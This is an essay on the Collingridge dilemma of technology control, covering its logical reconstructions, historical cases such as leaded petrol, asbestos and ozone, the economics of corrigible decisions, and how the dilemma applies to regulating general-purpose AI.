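# The Collingridge dilemma and the limits of monitoring for AI systems

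## What is the Collingridge dilemma?

The Collingridge dilemma is the argument that people can easily change a technology while it is young but do not yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time the harm is plain, the technology has become hard to change. David Collingridge, a researcher in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* and called it the "dilemma of control". It has since become a standard reference in technology assessment, the branch of policy research in which researchers try to work out the effects of new technologies while there is still time to act on them.

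Collingridge was active from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he considered whether we can control our technology to be among the most pressing questions of his time. He meant political control, in which people outside the firms and ministries that usually decide such things have a say in where a technology goes. His evidence came mainly from the 1960s and 1970s. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, lists nuclear power, the major sources of air and water pollution, and a longer look back at the history of the motor car. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which includes his account of why technologies become hard to change.

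### The argument and its form

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, begins from Collingridge's two conditions for a society to avoid harm from a technology. Somebody must know that the technology does harm or will do it, and it must be possible to change the technology so as to avoid the harm. Both are needed, because knowing about a harm doesn't prevent it, and people who are able to change the technology still have to know what to change.

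The two conditions tend to hold at different times. Early on, a society could control the technology but knows too little about the harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time it knows enough, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". He called the early problem the prediction horn and the later one the control horn.

Parson explains why people so rarely have both knowledge of a technology's effects and control over it. A young technology has few observable effects, since most appear only after people have built it into products, scaled it up and adjusted their lives around it. That same process creates owners, workers and customers with an interest in keeping the technology as it is, so it becomes harder to control as its effects become known. Another difficulty is that the benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and go to particular people, while the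 harms tend to arrive late and affect everyone a little.

Croy points out that Collingridge kept calling this a dilemma without ever writing it out as one. Croy's own reconstruction uses a pattern that logicians call a constructive dilemma, in which two alternatives cover all the cases and each leads somewhere bad. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive and slow.
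2. If it is at the early stage, control is not possible.
3. If it is at the late stage, control is not feasible.
4. Therefore control is either not possible or not feasible.

In symbols, with $E$ for early, $L$ for late, $P$ for "control is impossible" and $F$ for "control is infeasible", the premises are $E \lor L$, $E \to P$ and $L \to F$, and the conclusion is $P \lor F$. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny at least one premise.

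Croy also gives a version about strategies instead of stages:

1. A society tries to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they unfold.
2. If it predicts, it fails, because the predictions are unreliable.
3. If it reacts, it fails, because the technology has grown rigid.
4. Therefore it fails, for one reason or the other.

This version is the more useful of the two, because it shows what each proposed remedy has to attack. People who want better forecasts are disputing premise 2. Collingridge himself disputed premise 3: he advised societies to prefer decisions whose errors come to light quickly and cost little to undo. (Croy, who ends up as a critic, goes after premise 1 of the first version, on the grounds that most technologies sit somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.)

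Both reconstructions are stronger than Collingridge's own sentence. He wrote that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible", which leaves many cases in which it is only difficult, and control that is costly and slow can still be worth attempting. The late half of the dilemma is best read as a claim that control becomes expensive and slow. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that the argument rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and they remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. A government that accepts the whole argument therefore still can't tell from it whether a given technology is in the early stage.

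### The motor car in 1908

Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car. He argued that in 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but could not have predicted their effects on the air, the supply of non-renewable fuel and social life, or the problem of lead in petrol. These effects are now well known, but the car is very hard to change.

The records of the period support him, in a slightly unexpected way. By 1903, when Henry Ford organised his company, Americans already commonly believed that the car would soon replace the horse, according to Flink in *Early Implementation in America*. People also noticed harm, which in Britain meant dust. In July 1905 the member for Dudley asked whether the Royal Commission on motor cars could consider roadside cottagers who suffered from the dust of passing traffic, and was told that it could (Hansard, the official record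 of Parliament, 1905). That October the trade paper Commercial Motor, in *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905), printed a list of topics from an officer of the motoring organisations, which gave dust as the chief cause of feeling against the car. In May 1906 a minister told the Commons that local bodies were still sending him resolutions about dust and that he was passing them on to the Commission (Hansard, 1906). The Commission made 24 proposals. Cunnane, in *Royal conclusions*, mentions a 5 mph speed limit for certain heavy vehicles with hard tyres and a vehicle tax to pay for better roads.

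The government already had an inquiry into the right technology at about the right time, and citizens were writing in. But they wrote about dust, the nuisance they could see. Studying dust more diligently would not have led the commissioners to lead poisoning, since the United States settled on leaded petrol only in 1925. The Edwardians foresaw that the technology would be everywhere, which is easier than foreseeing what it would do once it was.

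The case also shows how short the period can be in which a technology is easy to control. American vehicle registrations rose from about 8,000 in 1900 to almost 500,000 in 1910. A decision in 1905 to wait five years for better evidence would have had much larger consequences than it seemed to at the time.

### Deciding under ignorance

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to respond to the prediction horn of the dilemma by trying to get better at prediction. His main reason rests on a distinction between two kinds of decision.

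In a decision under risk, the person deciding knows all the outcomes that might follow and can give each one a probability. Roulette is like this. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value. For an option $a$ and possible outcomes $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, that is

$$EV(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, v(a, s_i)$$

where $v(a, s_i)$ is how good or bad it would be to have chosen $a$ if $s_i$ came about. In a decision under ignorance, the list $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is itself incomplete. Some of the things that could happen have not occurred to anybody.

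A made-up example shows why this is worse than ordinary uncertainty. An official in 1908 is deciding whether to restrict the car or leave it alone. She lists two outcomes of leaving it alone: dust remains tolerable (probability 0.7, value 10) or becomes severe (probability 0.3, value −5). The expected value is 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, so if restriction is worth 3, she should leave the car alone. After studying dust for two years, she lowers the 0.7 to 0.6. The expected value falls to 4, and she should still leave the car alone. Her forecast has improved, but her decision is no better protected because her list omits the outcome that matters, mass lead poisoning. Had she known to include it, with a probability of 0.2 and a value of −100, and scaled down her original probabilities to make room, the expected value would have been 4.4 − 20 = −15.6.

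She could add a line for "something else", and she might even put a sensible probability on it. But she would also need to give it a value, which depends on what the something else turns out to be, and she does not know that.

Real forecasts often fail in this way. *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, concludes that projections for nuclear power usually go wrong because of an event outside the model's initial assumptions, rather than bad data or bad physics within them. Planners in fields such as climate and infrastructure now have methods that start from this difficulty, known as decision-making under deep uncertainty. *Control in Crisis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes practitioners of this approach as bringing "irreparable ignorance" to the foreground.

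Croy notices that Collingridge uses "ignorance" in two senses. The first is the official's problem above, being unable to list every possible future. The second is being unable to predict a technology's consequences well enough to justify controlling it. The second is a much weaker condition, because a society can have a particular harm on its list, with a named expert warning about it, and still lack the evidence that would persuade a legislature to act.

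Collingridge's other reason for giving up on forecasts came from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence never proves a scientific theory and that we can only criticize theories and drop the ones that fail. Collingridge applied this fallibilism to decisions. He rejected what he called justificationism, which Horner, who applies the argument to computer ethics, describes as the view that a decision is rational to the extent that the people making it can justify it. Horner gives several reasons why decision makers can't meet this standard. Complete information exists only about the past, whereas choices concern the future, and gathering even a useful fraction of it can take more time and money than anyone has. Values are also hard to justify, since a person who justifies one by appealing to a principle then has to justify the principle. If nobody can justify a big technological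 decision beforehand, a rational person stops trying to and works on finding out where the decision is wrong.

The appeal to Popper is the weaker of the two arguments, or at least it proves less than the dilemma needs. The dilemma is supposed to explain why new technologies are special, but if no decision can ever be justified, that applies to building another ordinary bridge as much as to launching an untried technology. The argument from the incomplete list does explain the difference, because we fill in the list through experience and have none with a new technology. On this argument, though, ignorance comes in degrees. Collingridge partly allows this when he writes, in a sentence that Liebert and Schmidt quote, that the development of a technology "cannot be foreseen in any detail", which still leaves room for some foresight.

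### Why technologies become hard to change

The control horn needs explaining, since it isn't obvious why people couldn't remake something they made. Collingridge found several causes, and the best known is entrenchment. Other technologies adapt to a technology and come to rely on it, so that, as Croy puts it, changing one means changing many. For example, a car with a different kind of engine needs different fuel, which needs different filling stations and mechanics with different training. People in a town whose shops and jobs are a drive apart can't give up driving until those are moved closer together. The glossary of ISSTI, a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, credits the concept to Collingridge and lists supporting institutions, economic advantage and "shared evaluations" as part of it. Shared evaluations contribute to entrenchment because people who are used to the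 car judge every alternative by how well it does what a car does.

Competition is another cause. Collingridge had in mind rivalry between firms, states or regional blocs. Genus and Stirling explain that competitors can become so sure of what the future will be that they compete only to reach it sooner, and nobody explores alternatives. A competitor that pauses to think falls behind. A later forum post, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, connects nuclear weapons to the dilemma. When the weapons were new, leading scientists and even many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but there was no agreement on how grave the threat was. Truman was only half persuaded, Stalin seems never to have considered the idea, and the weapons still exist.

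Long lead times work more simply, by delaying what people can learn from experience. Parson says Collingridge saw nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma. If a power station takes ten years to plan and build, whoever orders it must forecast conditions ten years ahead and gets no operating experience until then. An industry that orders more stations in the meantime repeats the decision before seeing its first result. If the decision was a mistake, the industry could have made it only once with a six-month lead time, at a fraction of the cost.

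Scale makes this worse. Genus and Stirling list the signs that Collingridge looked for: large units, heavy capital spending, dependence on specialised infrastructure and long lead times. Besides nuclear power, he studied system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. People build large units because they are often cheaper to run per unit of output, but the saving depends on the decision having been right. If a utility relies on a single huge plant and the design is bad, it has to choose between living with the fault and losing its whole supply. With a hundred small generators, it could replace them one at a time and learn as it went. Big commitments also attract people who defend them. *Entrapment in large technology systems* describes how financial and political commitments, and close ties between producers and the state,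 created inertia at THORP, a British plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. Inertia of this kind keeps an inferior technology going long after its owners should have abandoned it.

The hedging circle is the least familiar of the causes Collingridge gives. For example, electricity planners forecasting the next decade fear blackouts more than spare capacity, so they assume generous growth in demand, and the industry builds power stations to match. Consumers respond to the plentiful electricity by using more of it, which makes the forecast correct. The planners now have a good record and good reason to forecast the same way again. Investment in efficiency or in smaller, decentralised supply looks riskier each time, because the planners judge error by the failure to meet a demand that their own building programme helped to create. Even competent and honest planners can miss the mistake, if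 it is one, because their forecasts keep matching the outcomes.

Finally, there is the dogmatism of experts. Collingridge objected to arrangements that shielded one view from criticism, such as lopsided funding, official secrecy, and fields of research dominated by a handful of people, but not to experts disagreeing or acting as advocates. His example of such dominance was Kehoe, who in the 1930s had more scientific influence than anyone else on the question of lead in the environment, and whose work led others to accept a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that Yandell Henderson, a professor of physiology at Yale, had warned a conference during the American debate over leaded petrol that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease. So by the 1920s the harm was already a recognized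 possibility, and the obstacle was the second and weaker kind of ignorance, which a dominant expert can prolong for decades. Historians were also slow to correct their account. *Ethyl lead gas history* observes that American historians had treated the invention of leaded petrol as a heroic episode in technology, when they might have called it an avoidable disaster.

Parson describes a related mechanism that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters found in natural resource management. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fishery can yield, and political pressure pushes officials toward optimistic estimates, so boats take too many. As with the hedging circle and dogmatic experts, changing course is physically easy, but people don't recognize that they need to, so society never learns how difficult the remedy would be.

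### Detecting what nobody foresaw

If nobody can foresee a harm, somebody has to detect it after it has begun. Collingridge assumes this in his account of control. In a passage that Croy quotes, he imagines a controller who steers a system through its surroundings by adjusting whatever can be adjusted, and receives signals about how the system is behaving. The controller can't predict what will happen, but doesn't need to as long as the signals arrive.

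A monitor is any person, program or institution that supplies those signals by observing a system and reporting whether it has changed in a way that matters. It looks for transitions, in which the system passes from one lasting pattern of behaviour to another. A brief disturbance that leaves the pattern unchanged is not a transition. A transition can be abrupt, as when a reactor fails, or take decades, as when a population slowly absorbs lead.

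It matters whether a monitor is outside the system it watches or embedded in it. The British ministry that collected complaints about dust was a crude monitor, but it was outside the motor trade, and the cottagers who wrote to it could see the dust for themselves. An embedded monitor is part of the system it observes, reads only what that system records, or changes along with it. The planners in the hedging circle, for example, check their forecasts against electricity consumption that has already adjusted to the power stations the forecasts called for. A program that judges an AI model solely from the model's own logs is in a similar position. Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge framed the dilemma by looking at technology from the outside, much as an engineer looks at a machine tool. An embedded monitor can't assume that outside view.

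Detection also does not eliminate ignorance altogether. To build an instrument, or even to keep useful records, people must have some idea of what might go wrong, but they turned to monitoring because they lacked that knowledge. Croy observes that nobody in 1908 had the foresight or the means to monitor cars for air pollution. Dust was easy to detect because it was visible at once and landed on the person complaining. Lead was harder to detect, for a reason Henderson had recognized. He expected conditions to "grow worse so gradually" that the poisoning would creep up on people.

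A harm that is detected a time $D$ after it starts, and then takes a time $R$ to correct, lasts for $D + R$. Collingridge's account of inflexibility is mostly about $R$. But a technology becomes more entrenched while the harm goes unnoticed, so a delay in detection also increases $R$. If the monitor never detects the transition, $D$ has no upper limit, and it makes no difference how quickly people could have acted.

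## What did Collingridge advise, and does the advice survive its critics?

Collingridge advised societies to stop trying to get large technological decisions right the first time and to prefer decisions that they could put right later. He gave the advice in three forms, which he considered equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. In the definition that Croy quotes, a decision is highly corrigible if people would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake would cost them little and they could soon end it at small expense. (AI researchers later used "corrigible" for a system that accepts correction, which is a different idea.)

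Suppose a growing town has to choose between a tram line and more buses. If the planners misjudge where people will live, the bus company can change its routes in a month, but the tram tracks will stay in place for decades. Buying buses also leaves the town free to build a tram later. The buses may well cost more per passenger, though, and Collingridge accepted that flexible options usually cost more.

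Genus and Stirling describe parts of Collingridge's advice that short summaries leave out. He used the term "control cost" for what people must spend to apply a remedy once they know a decision was mistaken. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they abandon them. He also favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that a wrong choice leaves people not much worse off than a good one would have. Much of this came from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued for small changes to what already exists, while the people affected continually adjust to one another. Collingridge even said that we should avoid any decision we can't take in small steps.

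### What it costs to be able to correct a mistake

People pay for monitoring, $M$, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the decision turns out to be a mistake, which has probability $p$, it costs them $c$ a year over the $D + R$ years that they take to detect and correct it, and the remedy has a control cost $K$. The expected cost of being wrong, including the precautions against it, is then

$$M + p\,[\,c(D+R) + K\,]$$

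Here is an example with invented numbers. Two versions of a technology are equally good if nothing goes wrong. With option A, an error takes 5 years to come to light and 10 to correct, at a loss of 10 a year, so a mistake costs 150. Option B costs 20 more in monitoring, but an error comes to light after 1 year and takes 2 to correct, so a mistake costs only 30. Leaving $K$ aside, B is the cheaper choice if

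$$20 + 30p < 150p$$

which is true when $p$ is greater than one in six. A planner who puts the chance of error at one in ten should choose A, even though B is much easier to correct. If an error cost 100 a year instead of 10, B would be better at any probability above one in sixty.

A third option, C, can be corrected as quickly as B but has no extra monitoring. Errors come to light after 5 years, as with A, and take 2 years to correct, so a mistake costs 70. C beats A at every probability of error. B beats C only if $20 + 30p < 70p$, that is, if an error is more likely than not. Most of B's advantage over A therefore came from quick correction (80 of the 120 saved per mistake), and the monitoring on its own was fairly poor value. In practice quick correction also costs money, so a real planner would have to count both costs.

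### The forecasts that the advice depends on

Croy objects that nobody can do this arithmetic at the time when Collingridge wants people to act on it. In 1908 nobody expected air pollution from cars, so nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it or the cost of the error. The instruction to choose the most corrigible way of developing a new technology doesn't help a developer unless she knows roughly what each option costs. She also can't spend her whole budget on finding and fixing errors, so she has to decide how much to spend on corrigibility. Croy finds it ironic that Collingridge puts his hopes in the early days of a technology, when these costs are hardest to measure.

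Croy makes a similar objection to keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite, so it makes no sense to maximise it. People want to keep the options they will later wish they had, which again takes foresight. He also denies that the certainty of making mistakes justifies the sacrifices corrigibility requires, because the mistakes may be rare or trivial. When the goal is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, he thinks a less flexible path could be at least as reasonable as a flexible one.

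Collingridge's reply was that a controller who steers by signals can't predict how the system will fare in its environment, so he has to judge flexibility "from the system itself". Croy answers that people build technologies to achieve goals, and whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on the environment as well as the system.

I think Collingridge is partly right. An engineer can see that tram tracks take years to move without knowing why the town might want to move them. Planners can see the time to correct an error, the fixed costs and much of the control cost in the same way. When the more flexible option costs no more than the alternative, as C costs no more than A, people should prefer it whatever happens later. Croy is therefore mistaken about such pairs when he says that under gross ignorance one may as well choose at random among the known alternatives. But when flexibility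 costs extra, the planner again needs values for $p$ and $c$.

She may be able to get rough ones from experience. Genus and Stirling report that, for Collingridge, the knowledge people need to avoid big mistakes can be knowledge about a class of similar decisions, even when they know little about how the technology in question will perform. Say that half of all comparable projects have turned out to be mistakes. In the example, B is then better than A if

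$$20 + 0.5 \times 3c < 0.5 \times 15c$$

or if an error costs more than about 3.3 a year, a third of the figure I assumed. The planner has to judge whether a typical mistake in this class is at least that bad, which is a prediction, but it doesn't require her to name the mistake. This seems to me the best reply to Croy. It gives up Collingridge's claim to do without prediction and keeps most of his advice.

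However, it doesn't justify the monitoring. How long people take to detect an error depends on whether they are monitoring the right things, and nobody can determine that by examining the system. Option B's one-year detection time applies only to errors that its instruments can register. If they can register a share $q$ of the errors that might occur, B's monitoring saves 40 with probability $pq$ and costs 20, so it is worth buying (compared with option C) only when $pq$ exceeds one half. If they register fewer than half, the monitoring is a waste of money even when an error is certain. The Edwardians could not estimate $q$, because it depends on harms that they had not imagined.

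General records can help here, since people sometimes find a harm in them without understanding it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of fourteen case histories of hazards, gives an early example in its introduction. In 1854, cholera killed about 500 people in a London parish in ten days. John Snow, a physician, found that nearly all of the 83 people who had died around Golden Square by 5 September had drawn their water from the Broad Street pump. On 7 September he recommended disabling the pump, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. The Royal College of Physicians had rejected his theory of contaminated water as "untenable", and Robert Koch announced the discovery of the cholera bacterium only thirty years later.

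Removing the pump handle was a very corrigible decision. If Snow had been wrong, residents would have walked further for water until somebody put the handle back. But he had two advantages that an official worrying about cars in 1908 did not. He already suspected water and had published a pamphlet about it in 1849, so he knew to ask where the dead had got their water. Cholera also follows exposure within hours, so the deaths clustered around the pump, as they would not have if the illness had taken thirty years to appear.

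### Prediction by degrees

Croy would keep corrigibility and resolve the dilemma by "slipping between the horns", because he thinks people can gradually learn to make reliable predictions about many technologies. When they know very little, they should develop varied alternatives and make sure that some are corrigible. As their predictions begin to come true, they can concentrate on the most promising paths. Once they can reliably predict a danger from experience, they have a good reason to pay for corrigibility or to slow down.

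This is sensible, but a government would need to know how much it can predict in a given case. Croy asks whether the electric car of 1990 was a new technology in the way that the car of 1908 was. He thinks people could forecast the electric car's consequences far more accurately, and complains that Collingridge doesn't say how to tell the two situations apart. He calls finding the limits of prediction an empirical task.

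In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews how industrial democracies have managed these risks over the past several decades. He argues that the newness of a technology matters less than the newness of the way it does harm. A new factory process may still burn fuel and discharge waste, and chemists know what happens to those. In Croy's example, someone judging the electric car in 1990 could have asked about batteries and power stations. Most of the successes in environmental and safety regulation over this period involved harms that arose in familiar ways.

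These successes are also evidence against the control horn. Regulators usually started late, after millions of dirty cars were already on the road, and they often lost their first one or two fights with the industry. But as the number of cars grew, regulators could more easily show that pollution was serious enough to control, and as engineers demonstrated cleaner designs, they could more easily show that control was affordable. So political control of a technology can get easier as the technology ages, even though entrenchment makes it harder. Parson adds an important condition that the environment must not collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage before the regulators catch up.

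Parson's hardest cases are those in which scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use. Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, when the car was half a century old. Rachel Carson described in the early 1960s how pesticides accumulate in living things, and in the 1990s Theo Colborn and her colleagues found that some of the same chemicals disrupt hormones at much lower concentrations. Each claim was uncertain at first, so honest scientific doubt mixed with objections from firms that had something to lose. In these cases the dilemma works much as Collingridge described it. Parson adds two other groups of hard cases. One is technologies whose effects depend mainly on how people choose to use them, such as smartphones. The other is loosely defined fields, such as nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, where a regulator can't easily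 tell what to regulate.

### Safety without flexibility

Nuclear power is a difficult case for Collingridge's advice, though he regarded it as the strongest example of his dilemma. It has the large units and long lead times he warned against, yet Parson counts it, along with civil aviation, among the successes of risk management. He puts projected radiation deaths from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident at zero. The number also rounds to zero for the public around Fukushima, although the 2011 evacuation contributed to the deaths of about fifty ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people within a short time, and the estimate Parson uses adds about 4,000 later cancer deaths (other estimates vary widely). For comparison, he cites an estimate that air pollution from coal-fired power stations caused 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010.

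On his account, operators achieved this record through redundancy. Engineers built several layers of protection into equipment, procedures and training, so that one failure would not lead to the next. Competent organisations ran a fairly small number of plants, which made it practical to monitor them and share lessons between them. Hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules, because everyone could picture a reactor accident and dreaded it.

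I take this to show that a society can make an inflexible technology safe, so corrigibility is one good strategy among several, although Collingridge sometimes suggests it is the only rational one. But redundancy works against failures that designers have foreseen at least in outline, so it relies on prediction more than corrigibility does. Collingridge also objected to the money and time at stake if the whole programme was a mistake, and a low death toll doesn't answer that objection. Parson himself cautions that a few decades may be too short to judge very rare accidents, and that the United States, among other countries, still has no sound arrangement for its high-level waste.

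Parson's other unusual group of successes involves scientific research that some experts thought might be catastrophic. In the early 1970s, biologists suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They assessed the risks during the moratorium and then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and the feared disaster did not happen. Funders and small professional networks could enforce a pause in a way that nobody can with a product on sale to millions. Parson also allows that the assessment may have been a ritual and the scientists lucky.

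### Harms that nobody knew about and harms that people ignored

Monitoring can solve the problem only if people act on the results, and the history of asbestos gives little reason to assume they will. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust showed sharp, jagged particles under a microscope, and that workers who breathed it in any quantity had been injured. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, quote Thomas Legge, a former Chief Medical Inspector of Factories, who wrote in 1934 that opportunities for discovering and preventing asbestos disease "were badly missed". The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, and the European Union followed in 1999.

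In terms of the earlier formula, society took roughly forty-five years to detect the harm from asbestos dust and another hundred to ban the last common form of asbestos. The formula understates the total harm because it leaves out any that continues after people correct the decision. Asbestos cancers appear decades after exposure. When the European Environment Agency published its history, about 3,000 people a year were dying of asbestos disease in the United Kingdom, and the agency expected past exposure to cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years. In May 2000 the family of a hospital surgeon who had died of one of these cancers at 47 won £1.15 million in compensation. He had breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under Middlesex Hospital in London.

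Asbestos was only partly a case of ignored warnings. The European Environment Agency's preface lists it among the hazards that took people by surprise, but also dates the first credible warning to 1898. These statements can both be true if they refer to different harms. Deane warned about injury from dust, and the evidence on asbestos cancers, including mesothelioma, came later. For the first forty years or so, nobody had identified the danger. After that, officials knew enough to reduce the dust but did not yet know about the cancers. If they had acted fully on the smaller harm, they would also have prevented much of the larger one.

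The ozone layer is a better example of real ignorance followed by fairly quick action. Manufacturers had been producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) since the 1930s, and people used them in products such as spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorine from these gases could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1977, several years before most of Europe did anything similar. Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported measurements of severe ozone loss in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Under the protocol, countries have since phased out nearly all production of ozone-depleting substances.

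For about forty years, then, nobody knew of the harm, and no choice by regulators would have made much difference. The first warning came from chemical theory, eleven years before Farman's report. In this case prediction gave an earlier warning than monitoring, which supports Croy against Collingridge. But the prediction was still late by the standards of the dilemma, since an industry had already grown up around the gases, and even prompt action left some damage still to come. The agency expected thousands of additional skin cancers over the next half-century.

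A third case shows that something other than missing knowledge can delay regulation for years. Farmers used DES, a synthetic hormone, to make cattle grow faster. The United States banned this use in the 1970s, but the European Union did so only in 1987. Regulators in both places could read the same journals, so ignorance does not easily explain a gap of nearly ten years, though they may have weighed the same evidence differently.

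The European Environment Agency finds examples of both problems in its conclusions. In some cases nobody could have foreseen the harm, and in others people clearly ignored early warnings, even "loud and late" ones. The collection's preface ranks lack of political will above lack of trusted information as a cause of the delays. The agency's second collection, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), covers further hazards. According to PreventionWeb, a United Nations information service on disaster risk, it describes companies that hid or ignored evidence and scientists who played down risks, sometimes under pressure from vested interests, but five of its stories show the benefits of a quick response.

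The agency picked hazards that had already turned out to be real, so ignoring a warning looks foolish in every case. Several of the people who wrote the histories had also taken part in them (Farman wrote the chapter on ozone), which is another reason to be careful with this evidence. The cases do establish that long delays often followed a credible warning, but we can't use them to estimate how often a credible warning is right.

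### Who gets to correct the mistake

If officials fail to act on a warning for decades, better detection will help little, and the question becomes who can make them act. Genus and Stirling think readers of Collingridge have missed something close to this point. They looked at the literature on responsible research and innovation, a movement in science policy that asks researchers and funders to consider the effects of their work and consult the public as they go. Some writers in this literature discuss corrigibility as well as the dilemma, but few take up Collingridge's account of dogmatic experts, competition or scale, which reduces his advice to an engineer's procedure of watching for errors and fixing them.

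Collingridge wanted to extend control to people who usually have no say, and by 1992 he had come to think that learning by trial and error requires several interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling build on this to argue for holding innovators to account now for qualities that anyone can inspect, such as whether a project is open to outsiders and whether its owners could reverse it, instead of blaming them later for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. This fits well with decision under ignorance, since the public can find out that a project has no fallback without forecasting anything.

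It is less clear how the excluded would get this power. Genus and Stirling concede that Collingridge never explains how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence a decision when their opponents are much stronger. I also worry about the veto, because although it can stop a bad project at the start, an asbestos manufacturer could have used one to block the asbestos ban. Genus and Stirling raise a related drawback of small steps, which is that governments may need to make large changes quickly to deal with climate change. They answer that many small steps can add up to a transformation, but admit that the tension remains.

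Parson draws nearly the opposite lesson about institutions. If governments must impose controls before they understand a risk, they will need to tighten or loosen those controls repeatedly as evidence comes in. He would give more of that work to technically competent agencies, though he acknowledges that this moves authority away from elected bodies. An expert agency can probably revise a rule faster than a group whose members can each veto the change. But one dominant expert in such an agency could also keep a mistaken safety threshold in place, as Kehoe did with lead.

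Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, suggest involving the public earlier. They reject the view that innovation runs in a line from pure science through development to the market, with the public dealing with the results at the end. Much research now starts with a practical purpose, so the public can debate that purpose while the work is still being planned, without having to predict the consequences. This would help most when the purpose itself is objectionable. It would have done little about leaded petrol, because few people would have opposed its purpose, which was to stop engines from knocking.

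### Mistaken restrictions

Some libertarian writers on technology policy think the dilemma leads to bad policy because it encourages governments to restrict technologies while they are young. They associate it with the precautionary principle, which they understand as a rule that developers must first prove an innovation harmless. No developer can prove that. They also complain that advocates of early governance seldom say in detail what they would do instead. In their view, technology and society have always adapted to each other, and people will cope imperfectly, as they have before.

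This criticism misreads Collingridge. He thought early prediction was hopeless, so he could hardly recommend bans based on it, and Lindblom used the phrase "muddling through" before the critics did. Their practical worry is still fair. Liebert and Schmidt, who are sympathetic to Collingridge, remark that people who took his criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether. But people can muddle through only if they notice their mistakes in time to recover from them, which the asbestos workers did not.

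The European Environment Agency's first volume offers some evidence on how often precaution goes wrong, though less than it might seem to. Its editors wanted to include false positives, cases in which governments had acted against a hazard that wasn't real. They invited industry representatives to submit some, but no suitable examples emerged. Other people recommended an American publication that claimed to list about 25. The editors asked them for the strongest half-dozen, but they did not think any were robust enough to submit. The agency mentions preparations for the millennium bug as a possible false positive but doesn't decide whether they were one.

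One explanation is that unnecessary restrictions are rare, and another is that they are hard to detect. When a government wrongly permits a product, the people it harms eventually turn up in hospitals. When it wrongly forbids one, the people who would have benefited don't know who they are, and nobody gains the experience that would show the ban was a mistake. A permanent ban therefore does badly by Collingridge's own standard, because its errors may never be discovered. The moratorium on recombinant DNA did better, because the biologists used the pause to study the risk and ended it when they had an answer.

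## Does the dilemma apply to AI?

Parson counts artificial intelligence among his hard cases because a regulator can't easily tell what to regulate. Most of the recent debate concerns general-purpose AI, models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code or answering scientific questions. The two horns of the dilemma need separate tests, since a technology can be hard to predict but easy to change. On the evidence up to late 2026, the prediction horn applies to AI mostly in the weaker of Croy's two senses, and the control horn applies to some parts of the technology much more than to others.

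### The evidence dilemma

Governments set up the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition. That edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm.

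The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's but leaves out his control horn. Waiting lets harm continue, which would be true even if engineers could alter every AI system in an afternoon. The prediction horn also differs, because Collingridge thought that early control was easy and that people only lacked the knowledge to justify it, while Bengio and colleagues worry that the early measure may itself be a mistake and that people will then be stuck with it.

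Some rules require extra precautions for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power while it answers a question. A model below the threshold can therefore be more capable than the rule's writers expected.

The timing also differs, since the car took decades to pass from Collingridge's early stage to his late one. AI developers release new models so often that evidence about one model may arrive when people are already using its successor. Regulators can therefore be in the late stage for last year's model and the early stage for this year's. They can catch up if each new model does harm in familiar ways, because evidence then accumulates as it did for car exhaust, but they have to start again each time if new models do harm in new ways.

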